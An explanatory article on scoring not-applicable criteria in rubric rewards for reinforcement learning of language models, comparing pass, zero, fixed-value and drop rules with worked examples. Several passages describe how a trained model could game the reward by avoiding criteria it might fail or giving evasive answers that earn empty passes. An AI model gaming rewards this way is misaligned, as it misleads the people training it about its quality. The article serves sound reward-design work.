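# Scoring Not-Applicable Criteria in Rubric and Checklist Rewards

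## What a rubric reward is and when a criterion does not apply

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, some procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. Medical advice can't be checked this way, but it can be scored with a rubric reward. Someone lists the separate requirements for a good response, called criteria, and a judge, usually another language model, marks the response on each one. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, writes that rubric rewards developed gradually and have no single origin. Researchers had been asking language models for one overall score,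 and their scoring instructions grew more detailed until they amounted to checklists.

Some criteria on such a checklist have nothing to grade in a particular response. The reward designer must still decide what those criteria contribute to the total, and that decision affects what the model learns.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the calculation in a simple form. A prompt $x$ comes with $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$ and a function $c_j$ that equals 1 if the response $\hat{y}$ satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is

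$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The numerator is the weight the response earned and the denominator is the total weight available, so with positive weights the reward runs from 0 to 1. The paper divides by the total weight to make rewards comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weighting. Its rubrics had between 7 and 20 criteria, so with equal weights and no division, a perfect response to a 20-criterion prompt would earn nearly three times as much as one to a 7-criterion prompt.

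In their experiments, a language model wrote a separate rubric for each prompt and labeled every criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. They set the weights for these labels at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so avoiding the fault earns points. Other designs use negative criteria, which subtract points when the fault occurs.

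Take a small invented rubric with those weights. An adult asks what to do about a sore throat and a mild fever, and the criteria are:

- The response says which symptoms call for a doctor (Essential, 1.0).
- If the response recommends a medicine, it states the dose (Important, 0.7).
- The response suggests rest and fluids (Optional, 0.3).

The weights add up to 2.0. Response A covers the warning signs, suggests rest and fluids, and recommends paracetamol with a dose. It earns 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.0. Response B is the same except that it leaves out the dose, so it earns 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65.

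Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, and this variant got the best results overall. Here the judge decides how to treat inapplicable criteria, whereas with the weighted sum the designer has to decide. Because the judge's decision is folded into one overall rating, nobody can inspect or change the rule.

### How training uses the reward

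Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns these rewards into a training signal by comparing responses to the same prompt. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to estimate how good a reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

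$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, and every token (word or piece of a word) in the response gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses; Gunjal and colleagues used 16. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others to the same prompt. A reward of 0.65 therefore gives a positive advantage only if the group's average is lower than that. The same book notes that when nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages large.

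### A criterion with nothing to grade

Suppose response C names the warning signs and suggests rest and fluids, but recommends no medicine. The dose criterion is not applicable (N/A) because its condition does not hold, so the response can neither meet nor fail it.

The formula cannot represent that outcome because $c_j$ must be 0 or 1. Recent judge instructions also allow only two answers. In *RuACT* (2026), the judge must label every criterion PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT, and may choose PRESENT only if the response meets the entire criterion. The judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) answers true or false for one criterion at a time, and answers false if the response misses any part of it.

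A judge following such instructions can justify either passing or failing response C on this criterion. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and on that reading C passes and scores 1.0. A judge that looks for a dose finds none and marks a failure, so C scores 0.65. Small changes in wording may affect the result. A judge is more likely to pass C under "States the dose of any medicine it recommends" than under "States the dose of the recommended medicine", and a rubric's author could easily write either one without noticing that the choice matters.

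Under GRPO, the mark given to C determines whether training encourages or discourages the same medicine-free answer. This example treats A, B and C as one group and uses the population standard deviation. If C passes, the rewards are 1.0, 0.65 and 1.0, and the advantages are about +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. If C fails, the rewards are 1.0, 0.65 and 0.65, and the advantages are about +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71.

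A criterion can still apply when the thing it mentions is absent from the response. The *RuACT* instructions include the example "Does not mention strawberries", which the response "Apples are red" passes. A prohibition applies to every response, and a response can satisfy it by omitting what it prohibits. For a criterion that describes a fault, "false" is the good result because the criterion carries negative points. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, for example, a concise response gets "false" on "Is overly verbose". The dose criterion differs from both because it applies only when a condition holds.

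### Failed, not applicable, not assessable, or not graded

A criterion can receive no credit for four different reasons, and a system that stores only ones and zeros doesn't record which one applied. Clinical-trial screening has labels for most of them. A trial lists conditions that patients must satisfy and conditions that exclude them, and a screener checks each against the patient's record. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses four labels for these checks. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reuses the data and renames the labels MET, NOT_MET, INSUFFICIENT and NOT_APPLICABLE.

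| Outcome | Example with the dose criterion | Trial-screening label |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | The response recommends paracetamol and gives no dose | NOT_MET |
| Not applicable | The response recommends no medicine | NOT_APPLICABLE |
| Cannot be assessed | The response puts the dose in an attached chart that the judge cannot open | INSUFFICIENT |
| Grade missing | The judge's output breaks off before the verdict | None |

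INSUFFICIENT covers a record that mentions a symptom but not how long it lasted, when the criterion requires a minimum duration. More information would show whether the criterion is met, whereas response C would still have no dose to grade.

Of the 774 patient–criterion pairs from this data set that He and colleagues used for testing, 243 have the reference label INSUFFICIENT and 36 have NOT_APPLICABLE. A yes/no scheme would have mislabeled these pairs, which make up 36% of the total.

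Extra labels help only if the judge can tell them apart. Jin and colleagues examined 26 predictions that their annotators agreed were incorrect, and traced 26.9% of them to unclear definitions that led the system to confuse "not enough information" with "not applicable". He and colleagues describe a case in which the reference marks a reproductive exclusion as not applicable to an older adult, while both models they tested, each run in two ways, answered NOT_MET. They attribute the disagreement partly to annotation policy, which seems fair. Confusing these two labels is fairly harmless in trial screening, because neither rules the patient out, but in a rubric reward "not met" lowers the score.

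Judges can also fail to use a label they have been given. On another of the data sets that He and colleagues used, 142 conditions had the reference label INSUFFICIENT, but the general-purpose model Qwen Flash gave a definite yes or no to 128 of them. Adding an N/A option to a judge's instructions therefore does not guarantee that the judge will use it.

Software can also confuse "not applicable" with "cannot be assessed." *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric grading, lists forced judgments under uncertainty among the known weaknesses of language-model judges. To address this, it offers a "cannot assess" verdict, which users can choose to skip, score as zero, give partial credit or treat as a failure. But its default instructions for multiple-choice criteria tell the judge to select "not applicable" only when the question cannot be answered, for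 example because an attachment is missing or the text is garbled. Those cases should be labeled "cannot be assessed," and a judge that followed the instruction exactly would have no proper label for response C.

A missing grade is different again, because it shows a problem with the judge and gives no information about the response. He and colleagues count failed or missing outputs separately and call them "a technical outcome, not a clinical class". In their main tests, the worst run lost 4 of 952 verdicts. At that rate, rubric training would lose roughly one grade per prompt if each prompt had sixteen responses and each response had 7 to 20 separately judged criteria, which comes to between 112 and 320 verdicts. If the software records each missing grade as a zero, it lowers the reward of a response that may have done nothing wrong.

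*RuACT* has a rule that looks similar. If the software cannot extract a usable final answer from the model's output, it records every criterion as NOT_PRESENT. Without such a rule, an empty answer could earn credit for every prohibition on the list, since it does not mention strawberries either. This rule is easier to defend because a missing response is a real failure.

### When the prompt decides and when the response decides

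The applicable set is the set of criteria that apply to a given prompt and response. Applicability is prompt-level when the prompt alone determines whether a criterion applies. For example, the test data that Rao and Callison-Burch built for *Autorubric* include a specificity criterion with an N/A option for questions that do not call for concrete recommendations, such as definitional or philosophical ones. If a user asks what a word means, the criterion is N/A for every possible answer. Applicability is response-level when it also depends on the response. The dose criterion applies to responses A and B, which recommended a medicine, but not to C, which answered the same prompt without recommending one.

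Reusing one rubric across many prompts routinely produces prompt-level N/A. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) derived a reusable set of 20 criteria from human preference data and found that 11.5 of them (58%) applied to a typical prompt. For the other methods they tested, the share ranged from 82% for a rubric of four broad criteria to 3% for a rubric of 20 narrow ones.

Writing a new rubric for each prompt should remove much of this, since the writer can leave out whatever the prompt makes irrelevant, but it cannot do the same for response-level N/A. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) bases the rubric only on the prompt, uses it for every response, and bases each verdict on the particular response. The rubric's writer cannot know whether a given response will recommend a medicine, and so either writes a conditional criterion or leaves the dose out of the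 rubric. Efforts to make rubrics harder to exploit can also add conditions. One edit that Roy and colleagues allow when repairing a weak criterion is an "applicability gate", a clause that limits when the criterion counts.

When a criterion is N/A for a whole GRPO group, any fixed credit for it raises every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes that amount. When it is N/A for only some of the group, the credit changes how the responses rank. In that case the model also controls whether the condition holds, so training can teach it to recommend medicines more often or to stop recommending them.

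The two can also be hard to keep separate in practice. A designer can decide prompt-level applicability once, before training, and apply that decision to the whole group. A judge that sees one response at a time may instead decide it differently for different responses to the same prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that a judge can easily misjudge applicability. Specificity was N/A in 9 of 100 conversations in their reference labels, and the judge, Gemini-3-Flash, chose N/A in 10 others that had a reference score.

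## Four rules for scoring a criterion that does not apply

When a judge marks a criterion N/A, the reward formula must either give it a score or leave it out. Designers mostly use one of four simple rules. The pass rule gives the criterion full credit, the zero rule gives it none, and the fixed-value rule gives it a set amount in between, often one half. These three rules keep the criterion in the denominator, while the drop rule removes it from both the numerator and the denominator.

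The sore-throat answer that recommends no medicine scores 1.0 under the pass rule and 0.65 under the zero rule. These are the same scores it gets when a yes-or-no judge passes or fails it on the dose. It scores 1.65/2.0 = 0.825 if an N/A criterion earns half credit, and 1.3/1.3 = 1.0 under the drop rule. The pass and drop rules give the same score here only because the answer met every criterion that applied.

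### What each rule ranks by

Take a rubric with $N$ equally weighted criteria. For a given response, $n$ of them apply, and the response meets $m$ of those and fails the other $f = n - m$. That leaves $N - n$ criteria marked N/A. The four scores are

$$S_{\text{pass}} = \frac{m + (N-n)}{N} \qquad S_{\text{zero}} = \frac{m}{N} \qquad S_{v} = \frac{m + v(N-n)}{N} \qquad S_{\text{drop}} = \frac{m}{n}$$

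where $v$ is the value that the fixed-value rule assigns. If the weights differ, each count becomes the total weight of the criteria it counts.

Every response to a prompt faces the same $N$. Writing $n$ as $m + f$ then shows what separates one response from another:

$$S_{\text{pass}} = 1 - \frac{f}{N} \qquad S_{\text{zero}} = \frac{m}{N} \qquad S_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m - f}{2N} \qquad S_{\text{drop}} = \frac{m}{m+f}$$

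The pass rule ranks responses by fewest failures, regardless of successes, so a response that meets nine criteria and fails one ties with one that meets one and fails one. The zero rule ranks by most successes, regardless of failures. The one-half rule ranks by successes minus failures. The drop rule ranks by the fraction of applicable criteria met, so one success out of two ties with five out of ten.

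For a general $v$, the fixed-value score is

$$S_v = v + \frac{(1-v)\,m - v f}{N}$$

so one failure cancels $v/(1-v)$ successes. That is one success at $v = 0.5$, three at $v = 0.75$ and nine at $v = 0.9$. The zero and pass rules are the two ends of this scale, $v = 0$ and $v = 1$.

The drop rule fits the same pattern if $v$ may differ between responses. Suppose each N/A criterion earns the response's own average on the criteria that did apply, $m/n$:

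$$\frac{m + (N-n)\frac{m}{n}}{N} = \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{n + (N-n)}{N} = \frac{m}{n}$$

The result equals the drop score, so removing an item is the same as filling it in with the response's own average, or spreading its weight over the remaining items. A response that meets 90% of its applicable criteria gets 0.9 for each N/A criterion, and one that meets 30% gets 0.3. Dropping items therefore still involves a guess that the response would have done as well on the missing items as on the others.

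If all the responses to a prompt have the same number of applicable criteria, all four rules rank them in the same order, by $m$. This happens whenever applicability is set at the prompt level and the judge applies it consistently. If one response has at least as many successes as another and no more failures, no rule ranks it lower. Two rules can put a pair of responses in opposite orders only if one response has both more successes and more failures than the other, which usually means that more of the rubric applied to it.

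### Ten criteria and three winners

Here is a new example with ten equally weighted criteria and three responses to one prompt.

| Response | Apply | Met | Failed | N/A | Pass | Zero | One half | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | **0.90** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | **0.71** |
| C | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.70 | **0.70** | **0.70** | 0.70 |

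A ranks first under the pass rule, B under the drop rule, and C under both the zero rule and the one-half rule. C scores 0.70 under all four rules because every criterion applied to it. A moves from first place to last depending on the rule, and eight of the nine criteria that earn it credit under the pass rule did not apply to it.

With a fixed value of $v = 1/2$, C wins, as it does under the zero rule, but a higher value can change the winner. A scores $(1 + 8v)/10$, B scores $(5 + 3v)/10$ and C stays at 0.70. C wins while $v$ is below 2/3, B wins between 2/3 and 0.8, and A wins above 0.8. These thresholds come from the differences between the responses. C has three more applicable criteria than B and meets two more, a rate of 2/3. B has five more than A and meets four more, a rate of 0.8. Under the fixed-value rule, making more criteria applicable raises a response's score only if the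 response meets them at a rate higher than $v$, so this rule also gives the model a reason to write more or less.

The counts alone can't determine whether A, B or C is the best response. A may be a short, sensible answer to a simple question, or it may have avoided nearly everything the user needed, and its counts would be the same either way. Any argument for one of the rules therefore has to be based on what an N/A mark means.

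### Full credit and the empty pass

The argument for the pass rule starts from classical logic, where an "if" statement with a false condition is vacuously true. The pass score is the share of the rubric's conditionals that are true of the response.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, adopted the same reading in its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which are requirements for making websites usable by people with disabilities. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Success criteria not applicable*, Henry (2009) quoted the official explanation that a site conforms if none of its content violates a criterion, so a criterion that applies to none of the site's content counts as satisfied. The UK Department for Education (DfE) follows this rule for its own services. Its *Determine conformance* gives the example of a website without audio or video, which satisfies the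 criteria on audio and video.

Under the guidelines, a page satisfies a criterion when the criterion "does not evaluate to 'false'" for that page. Asked on another W3C list what makes a criterion evaluate to false, Nevile (2018) replied that it takes a sound argument that the content failed the stated requirements. On that view, whoever alleges a failure has to prove it. A rubric judge following this standard would also pass a response it could not assess, because it would have no sound argument that the response failed. It would therefore treat "not applicable" and "cannot be assessed" alike, although trial screeners take care to separate them.

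W3C's rule serves a yes-or-no decision, though. According to DfE, a service must meet its stated conformance level in full, so one failure rules out conformance regardless of how many criteria pass. Pass and drop are interchangeable for that decision, because if at least one criterion applies, both give 1.0 exactly when nothing failed. They can differ when someone reports a percentage. An evaluator at the accessibility firm WebKeyIT pointed out on a W3C list that a static page with no multimedia or forms gets passes on many criteria that don't apply to it, which makes it look "superior in any scoring". The evaluator conceded that such a page may well be more accessible, and the firm recorded a pass for those criteria anyway. A rubric reward is also this kind of score, so the same problem applies to it, while W3C's original justification mostly does not.

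The pass rule can also compress scores into a narrow range, because a response that fails every applicable criterion still scores $1 - n/N$. At the applicability rates Roy and colleagues measured, the lowest possible score would be about 0.43 for their reusable rubric and about 0.97 for the rubric of 20 narrow criteria.

Hardware engineers ran into empty passes decades ago. Before manufacturing a chip, engineers can use a program called a model checker to test whether the design satisfies a formal specification in every possible run. If the specification requires that every request eventually receives a grant, a design in which no request can ever occur passes vacuously. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also reported that these passes always pointed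 to a real problem in the design, the specification or the modeled environment.

Software can find these cases using the definition in Purandare and Somenzi (2002), under which a formula passes vacuously if it passes and some part of it could change arbitrarily without affecting the result. In the design with no requests, any other claim could replace "receives a grant" and the formula would still pass. Current tools run a cruder version of this check. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation for a commercial verification tool, describes adding a statement that is certain to fail at the end of each rule. If the rule still passes, no input reached that statement, and the original proof covered nothing. Certora warns that this is a poor measure of coverage, because a rule passes the check as soon as one input reaches its assertions. *Static coverage in deductive software verification*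 goes further for programs written in Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking. Its method detects contradictory assumptions that make proofs vacuous, and it produced useful warnings on a large body of real code with a reasonable amount of computation.

When a judge has no N/A option, a rubric designer could borrow the substitution trick. The designer gives the judge both the dose criterion and a version with an absurd ending, such as "If the response recommends a medicine, it states the dose in Roman numerals". A response that passes both almost certainly does so because it recommended no medicine. This requires one extra judge call per conditional criterion, and a language model, unlike a model checker, may answer the two versions inconsistently.

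IBM's finding that vacuous passes always signal a fault applies less well here. A request line that never carries a request is broken, but an answer to a sore-throat question can be perfectly good without mentioning a medicine. The remaining objection is that the pass rule gives response A 0.8 of a point for eight untested criteria, which provide no information about how good the response is.

### Void criteria and the called-off bet

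In the 1930s the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti proposed an account of conditionals with three outcomes instead of two. For example, suppose someone bets that a horse will win if it runs. The bet succeeds if the horse runs and wins, and fails if it runs and loses. If the horse doesn't run, the bet is off and the bettor gets the stake back. That outcome is neither a loss nor a win, though classical logic would suggest it is a win.

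The fair price of such a bet leads straight to the drop rule. A ticket costs $p$, pays 1 if the horse runs and wins, pays nothing if it runs and loses, and refunds $p$ if it does not run. The price is fair when it equals the expected payment:

$$p = P(\text{runs and wins}) + p\,P(\text{does not run}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{P(\text{runs and wins})}{P(\text{runs})}$$

This is the conditional probability of winning given that the horse runs. If we replace the probabilities with a response's own frequencies, $m/N$ for criteria that apply and are met and $(N-n)/N$ for criteria that do not apply, the price is $m/n$. The refund corresponds to the fill-in value in the earlier derivation, so the two calculations are the same. The two accounts of "if" give very different results for response A. In the classical sense, 90% of its conditionals are true, but it met only 50% of those whose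 condition held.

The ratio of criteria met to criteria that apply seems the right estimate of how well a response handles the requirements it faces, but only if the model can't influence which criteria apply. Prompt-level applicability satisfies this condition because the user's question decides what applies. With response-level applicability, the model can raise its ratio by avoiding criteria it might fail. It could recommend a medicine only when it is sure of the dose, which may be good medical practice, or avoid every topic on which it might make a mistake, which is much less desirable.

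The drop rule is easier to defend when a grade is missing, because the tested model usually can't cause the grader to fail. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, marks a sample as unscored and leaves it out of the denominator if the grader model's output contains no usable grade, according to the *Scoring Policy* page of its documentation. Some clinical audits use a one-sided version of the drop rule, in which they exclude an exempt patient only if the patient's care failed the criterion.

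### No credit, or a fixed amount

Some classroom software uses the zero rule. RCampus' *Unscored rubric criteria*, a help page for an online grading tool, explains that unscored criteria get zero points and lists two reasons for leaving one unscored: the student has not done the work, or the teacher is grading only some of the criteria. Zero makes sense for missing work. But when the teacher has skipped the criterion, the zero does not measure the student's performance, and it can distort the ranking unless the teacher skips the same criterion for everyone.

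In a language-model rubric, the zero rule effectively turns "If the response recommends a medicine, it states the dose" into "The response recommends a medicine and states the dose", since only a response that does both earns the credit. The strength of the case for the rule therefore depends on how desirable it is for the condition to hold. For a sore throat the case is weak, because rest and fluids may be all the patient needs. It is stronger for a research assistant and the criterion "If the response cites a study, it gives the sample size", since an answer that cites no studies is probably worse. But a designer who wants citations could ask for them in a separate criterion, where the judge's verdict would show what went wrong.

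The zero rule has the practical advantage that nobody can earn points by leaving things out. On a rubric of conditional criteria, an empty answer scores 0 under this rule, while the pass rule gives it 1.0, the one-half rule gives it 0.5, and the drop rule leaves its score undefined (0/0).

Scoring an N/A criterion as one half, which appeals to designers who want it neither to help nor to hurt, is neutral only for a response that meets half of its applicable criteria. The model that Rao and Callison-Burch trained on rubric rewards with their Autorubric framework averaged 0.756 on 81 validation prompts before training and 0.795 at its best checkpoint. For a response near either average, every N/A mark worth one half lowers the score. If one of ten criteria is N/A and the response has a success rate of 0.75 on the other nine, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.725. A value near the model's average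 success rate would be closer to neutral, but it would need adjusting as the model improved.

The rules also differ in which judging errors affect the score. The pass rule counts only failures, so confusing "met" with "not applicable" does not change the score. The zero rule counts only successes, so confusing "failed" with "not applicable" does not change it either. This favors the zero rule, because the models He and colleagues tested made this kind of error. Under one half and the drop rule, all three labels affect the score. If a judge wrongly changes response A's one failure to N/A, A's score rises from 0.50 to 0.55 with one half, from 0.90 to 1.00 under the pass rule, and from 0.50 to 1.00 under the drop rule.

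### Autorubric's strategies for criteria it cannot assess

Autorubric lets users choose among several of these rules with one setting. Its documentation includes a sample rubric for explaining the Industrial Revolution, with positive criteria labeled Causes (30 points), Effects (30), Structure (12) and Britain (8), and a negative criterion, Errors (−15). Autorubric divides the weighted sum by the total positive weight, here 80, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The last column below shows the score for an invented response that meets Causes and Effects, fails Structure, contains no errors, and gets a "cannot assess" verdict on Britain.

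| Strategy | What it does with the criterion | Equivalent rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIP (default) | Removes it from numerator and denominator | Drop | 60/72 = 0.83 |
| ZERO | Adds nothing and keeps it in the denominator | Zero | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| PARTIAL | Gives it a value that the user sets, such as 0.5 | Fixed value | 64/80 = 0.80 |
| FAIL | Assumes the worst case | Zero, for positive criteria | 60/80 = 0.75 |

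ZERO and FAIL differ only for negative criteria. Suppose a response meets all four positive criteria and the judge cannot assess Errors. ZERO subtracts nothing and gives 80/80 = 1.0, while FAIL subtracts the penalty as if the fault had occurred and gives 65/80 = 0.81. No strategy is named after the pass rule, but PARTIAL with a value of 1 should have the same effect on positive criteria.

Rao and Callison-Burch built these strategies mainly to handle uncertainty. Their first version lists inapplicability, along with missing information, as a reason a criterion might not be assessable, and the framework scores an N/A option the same way as a "cannot assess" verdict. But the two situations can call for different treatment. An evaluator who cannot open an attachment may reasonably give no credit for what might be in it, as FAIL does. Applied to the dose criterion, FAIL would penalize an answer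 for omitting the dose of a medicine it never recommended. Because one setting covers both cases, a user cannot choose FAIL for the attachment without also applying it to the dose.

For yes-or-no criteria, the setting may never take effect. The default instructions define MET as the described thing being present and UNMET as it being absent, and they tell the judge to use "cannot assess" rarely. A judge following them would find no dose in the medicine-free answer and probably return UNMET. The software would then in effect apply the zero rule, even with SKIP selected.

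The authors did use SKIP in their own experiment with CHARM-100, their set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The rubric has six criteria with a total weight of 43, of which specificity accounts for 6. When the judge chose N/A for specificity, SKIP reduced the denominator to 37. SKIP used only the judge's label, so it also removed specificity in the 10 conversations where the judge had wrongly chosen N/A. It kept specificity in the score for 3 conversations whose reference label was N/A, because the judge had not chosen N/A for them.

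SKIP mishandled the 10 conversations in which the judge should have graded specificity. According to the published label counts, the reference label was "somewhat vague" (worth 0.33) in 5 of them and "moderately specific" (worth 0.67) in the other 5. A response with full marks elsewhere and a "somewhat vague" rating should score 0.91, but a mistaken N/A raises it to 1.00. The error is modest because specificity carries only 14% of the weight, but it could decide a close comparison. Current versions of the software add an N/A option to every multiple-choice criterion by default, whereas only specificity had one in the experiment, so the judge now has more opportunities to make this mistake.

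### Recomputing stored verdicts

Anyone with stored verdicts can find out whether the choice of rule matters for their own data. Judging is the expensive part. In another of their experiments, Rao and Callison-Burch paid \$130.06 for 5,586 separate judgments of answers to research questions. Rescoring verdicts like these under a different rule takes no new judgments, only a few lines of code:

```python
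def scores(verdicts, v=0.5):      # each is "met", "failed" or "na"
    N = len(verdicts)
    m = verdicts.count("met")
    f = verdicts.count("failed")
    na = verdicts.count("na")
    return {
        "pass":  (m + na) / N,
        "zero":  m / N,
        "fixed": (m + v * na) / N,
        "drop":  m / (m + f) if m + f else None,
    }
```

To compare the rules, a user can run this on every response to each prompt and count the prompts for which the top response changes from one rule to another. Responses A, B and C would count as a change for every pair of rules except zero and one half. Every response without a failure scores 1.0 under the pass rule, so several responses can tie for first. A sensible convention is to count a change only when no response comes first under both rules, and to report the number of ties separately.

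The test needs N/A stored as its own label. If the judge could answer only yes or no, someone has to check by hand whether a sample of the conditional criteria applied. It also helps to first check how often the number of applicable criteria differs between responses to the same prompt. For prompts where the number never differs, all four rules must choose the same winner.

If changing the scoring rule changes the winner on, say, 10% of prompts, that figure is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to compare it with the effect of changing the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models score three AI systems on the same research questions, and the judges agreed on the best system for 57% of the questions. If changing the scoring rule changes far fewer winners than changing the judge does, improving the judge is a better use of effort. However, some disagreement between judges is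 random and tends to average out over many prompts, while a scoring rule shifts results in the same direction every time.

Reading the responses to ten or twenty of the prompts where the winner changes should be enough to show whether the low-failure responses are concise or evasive, which can't be determined from the table of A, B and C. A low count early in training also needs to be checked again later, because the stored responses come from the current model, and a model trained under a different rule would learn to write different ones.

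## Dropping criteria and redistributing their weight

The drop formula $m/n$ spreads the weight of N/A criteria over all remaining criteria. Many current systems group criteria into categories, so their designers must decide whether that weight can move to other categories. They must also decide who marks a criterion N/A and what score to give when hardly any criteria remain.

### Deciding applicability before grading

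*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks that ask an AI agent to build a financial spreadsheet from scratch. Its rubric has 129 criteria in 12 categories. The 93 universal criteria apply to every task, while the 36 conditional criteria apply only when the task calls for the feature they check, such as several business units or a fiscal year that differs from the calendar year.

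Before grading, each task's author marks which of the 36 conditional criteria apply, and the judge never sees the others. Between 12 and 33 apply, so each task ends up with 105 to 126 criteria.

Each criterion has a base weight $b_i$ of 12, 5, 2 or 1, depending on its importance. Nine criteria also have a discount factor $d_i$ of 0.35, because an agent can largely meet them by keeping what the starting file already contained. For all others $d_i = 1$. If $A_c$ is the set of applicable criteria in category $c$, and $W_c$ is that category's fixed share of the total score, then criterion $i$ carries

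$$w_i = W_c \cdot \frac{b_i d_i}{\sum_{j \in A_c} b_j d_j}$$

The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the spreadsheet meets. When a criterion drops out, the denominator shrinks and the weights of the other criteria in the category grow in proportion, but the category's share stays the same.

The assumptions category, for instance, is worth 7% of the score, and the discounted base weights of its seven criteria add to 11.90. One criterion, with a base weight of 5, requires a single labeled date to control every time period in the model. It is worth 5/11.90 of the 7%, or 2.94% of the total score. Some small tasks have no constants worth naming, so a criterion about named cells, with a base weight of 1, is dropped. The sum then falls to 10.90, and the date criterion's share rises to 3.21%.

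Because the task's author decides applicability without looking at any agent's work, an agent cannot improve its score by making a difficult criterion inapplicable. But the author can't foresee everything an agent might do. One conditional criterion requires the spreadsheet to disclose any macros (small programs stored inside the file). If the author marks it N/A and an agent adds a macro anyway, the judge has no criterion for checking whether the macro is disclosed.

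MBABench-2.0 also reports a pass rate, which N/A criteria affect differently from the score. A spreadsheet passes if its final calculations are all correct and it fails at most one, two, three and two criteria at the four levels of importance, from most to least important. These limits are the same whether 105 or 126 criteria apply, so an N/A criterion has the same effect as one that the spreadsheet met. The benchmark therefore uses the drop rule for its score and, in effect, the pass rule for its pass rate.

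### Keeping the weight in the category or sharing it overall

Poeltl and colleagues fix each category's share of the score so that scores mean the same thing across tasks and a category's importance does not depend on how many criteria it contains. Formatting has 36 criteria and 9.5% of the score, while accuracy has 3 criteria and 19%. Fixing the shares matters most for categories with many conditional criteria. In the structure category, 17 of the 27 criteria are conditional, so if the weight of dropped criteria could move to other categories, structure would count for much less on simple tasks than on complicated ones.

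But fixed shares can give one criterion a very large weight. Suppose a rubric has two categories, each with five equally weighted criteria and worth half the score. Four criteria in one category are N/A, which leaves one there and five in the other. Two responses, D and E, are scored on these same six criteria.

| | Weight stays in the category | All remaining criteria share equally |
|---|---|---|
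| Weight of the lone survivor | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Weight of each of the other five | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| D fails the survivor and meets the other five | 0.50 | **0.83** |
| E meets the survivor and three of the other five | **0.80** | 0.67 |

Both columns use the drop rule, but a different response scores higher in each. The four simple rules give the same ranking when the same criteria apply to every response, but only because the remaining criteria keep their relative weights. Redistributing weight within categories changes those relative weights, so it can change the ranking even when applicability depends only on the prompt.

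The better choice depends on whether the remaining criterion can represent its whole category. Giving it half the score seems defensible if it is a safety criterion that requires the response to tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, but not if it is a formatting criterion that requires right-aligned numbers.

The flexibility category in MBABench-2.0 is much like the invented one. Four of its five criteria are conditional, and on a task where none of the four applied, the fifth would carry the category's entire 6.5% of the score. That is a lot for one criterion in a rubric of more than 100, but far less than half the score. The rubric has 12 categories, none worth more than 19%, which limits how much weight a single criterion can gain.

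### Letting the judge or the test environment decide

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, leave the decision to the judge. DEER is a benchmark for long research reports, and its judge, GPT-5.2, gives each of 101 rubric items a mark from 1 to 10 or the label N/A. The software then averages upward through several levels, leaving out every N/A. Some items measure coverage, meaning whether the report contains what it should, and others measure the quality of what it contains. For a criterion $c$ with a set $I^T$ of marked items of type $T$, each with a mark $s_i$, the type's score is

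$$S^T(c) = \frac{1}{|I^T|} \sum_{i \in I^T} s_i$$

A criterion's score is the average of its coverage and quality scores. Each subdimension's score is the average of its criteria's scores, and each dimension's score is the average of its subdimensions' scores. A subdimension or dimension with no scores to average is marked N/A and left out of the average at the next level.

This is the same as keeping weight within the category at every level. For example, a criterion might have three coverage items marked 8, 8 and 2 and one quality item marked 9. The coverage items average 6, and averaging that with the quality mark gives the criterion a score of 7.5. Each coverage item has a weight of one sixth, and the quality item has a weight of one half. If the judge changes the two 8s to N/A, the remaining coverage item's weight rises from one sixth to one half, and the criterion's score falls to 5.5.

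Scoring coverage separately from quality gives some protection against reports that leave things out. If a report never states its limitations, a judge can reasonably mark the quality of that discussion N/A, but the report still gets a low coverage score. The protection fails if the judge also marks coverage N/A, which it decides separately for each report.

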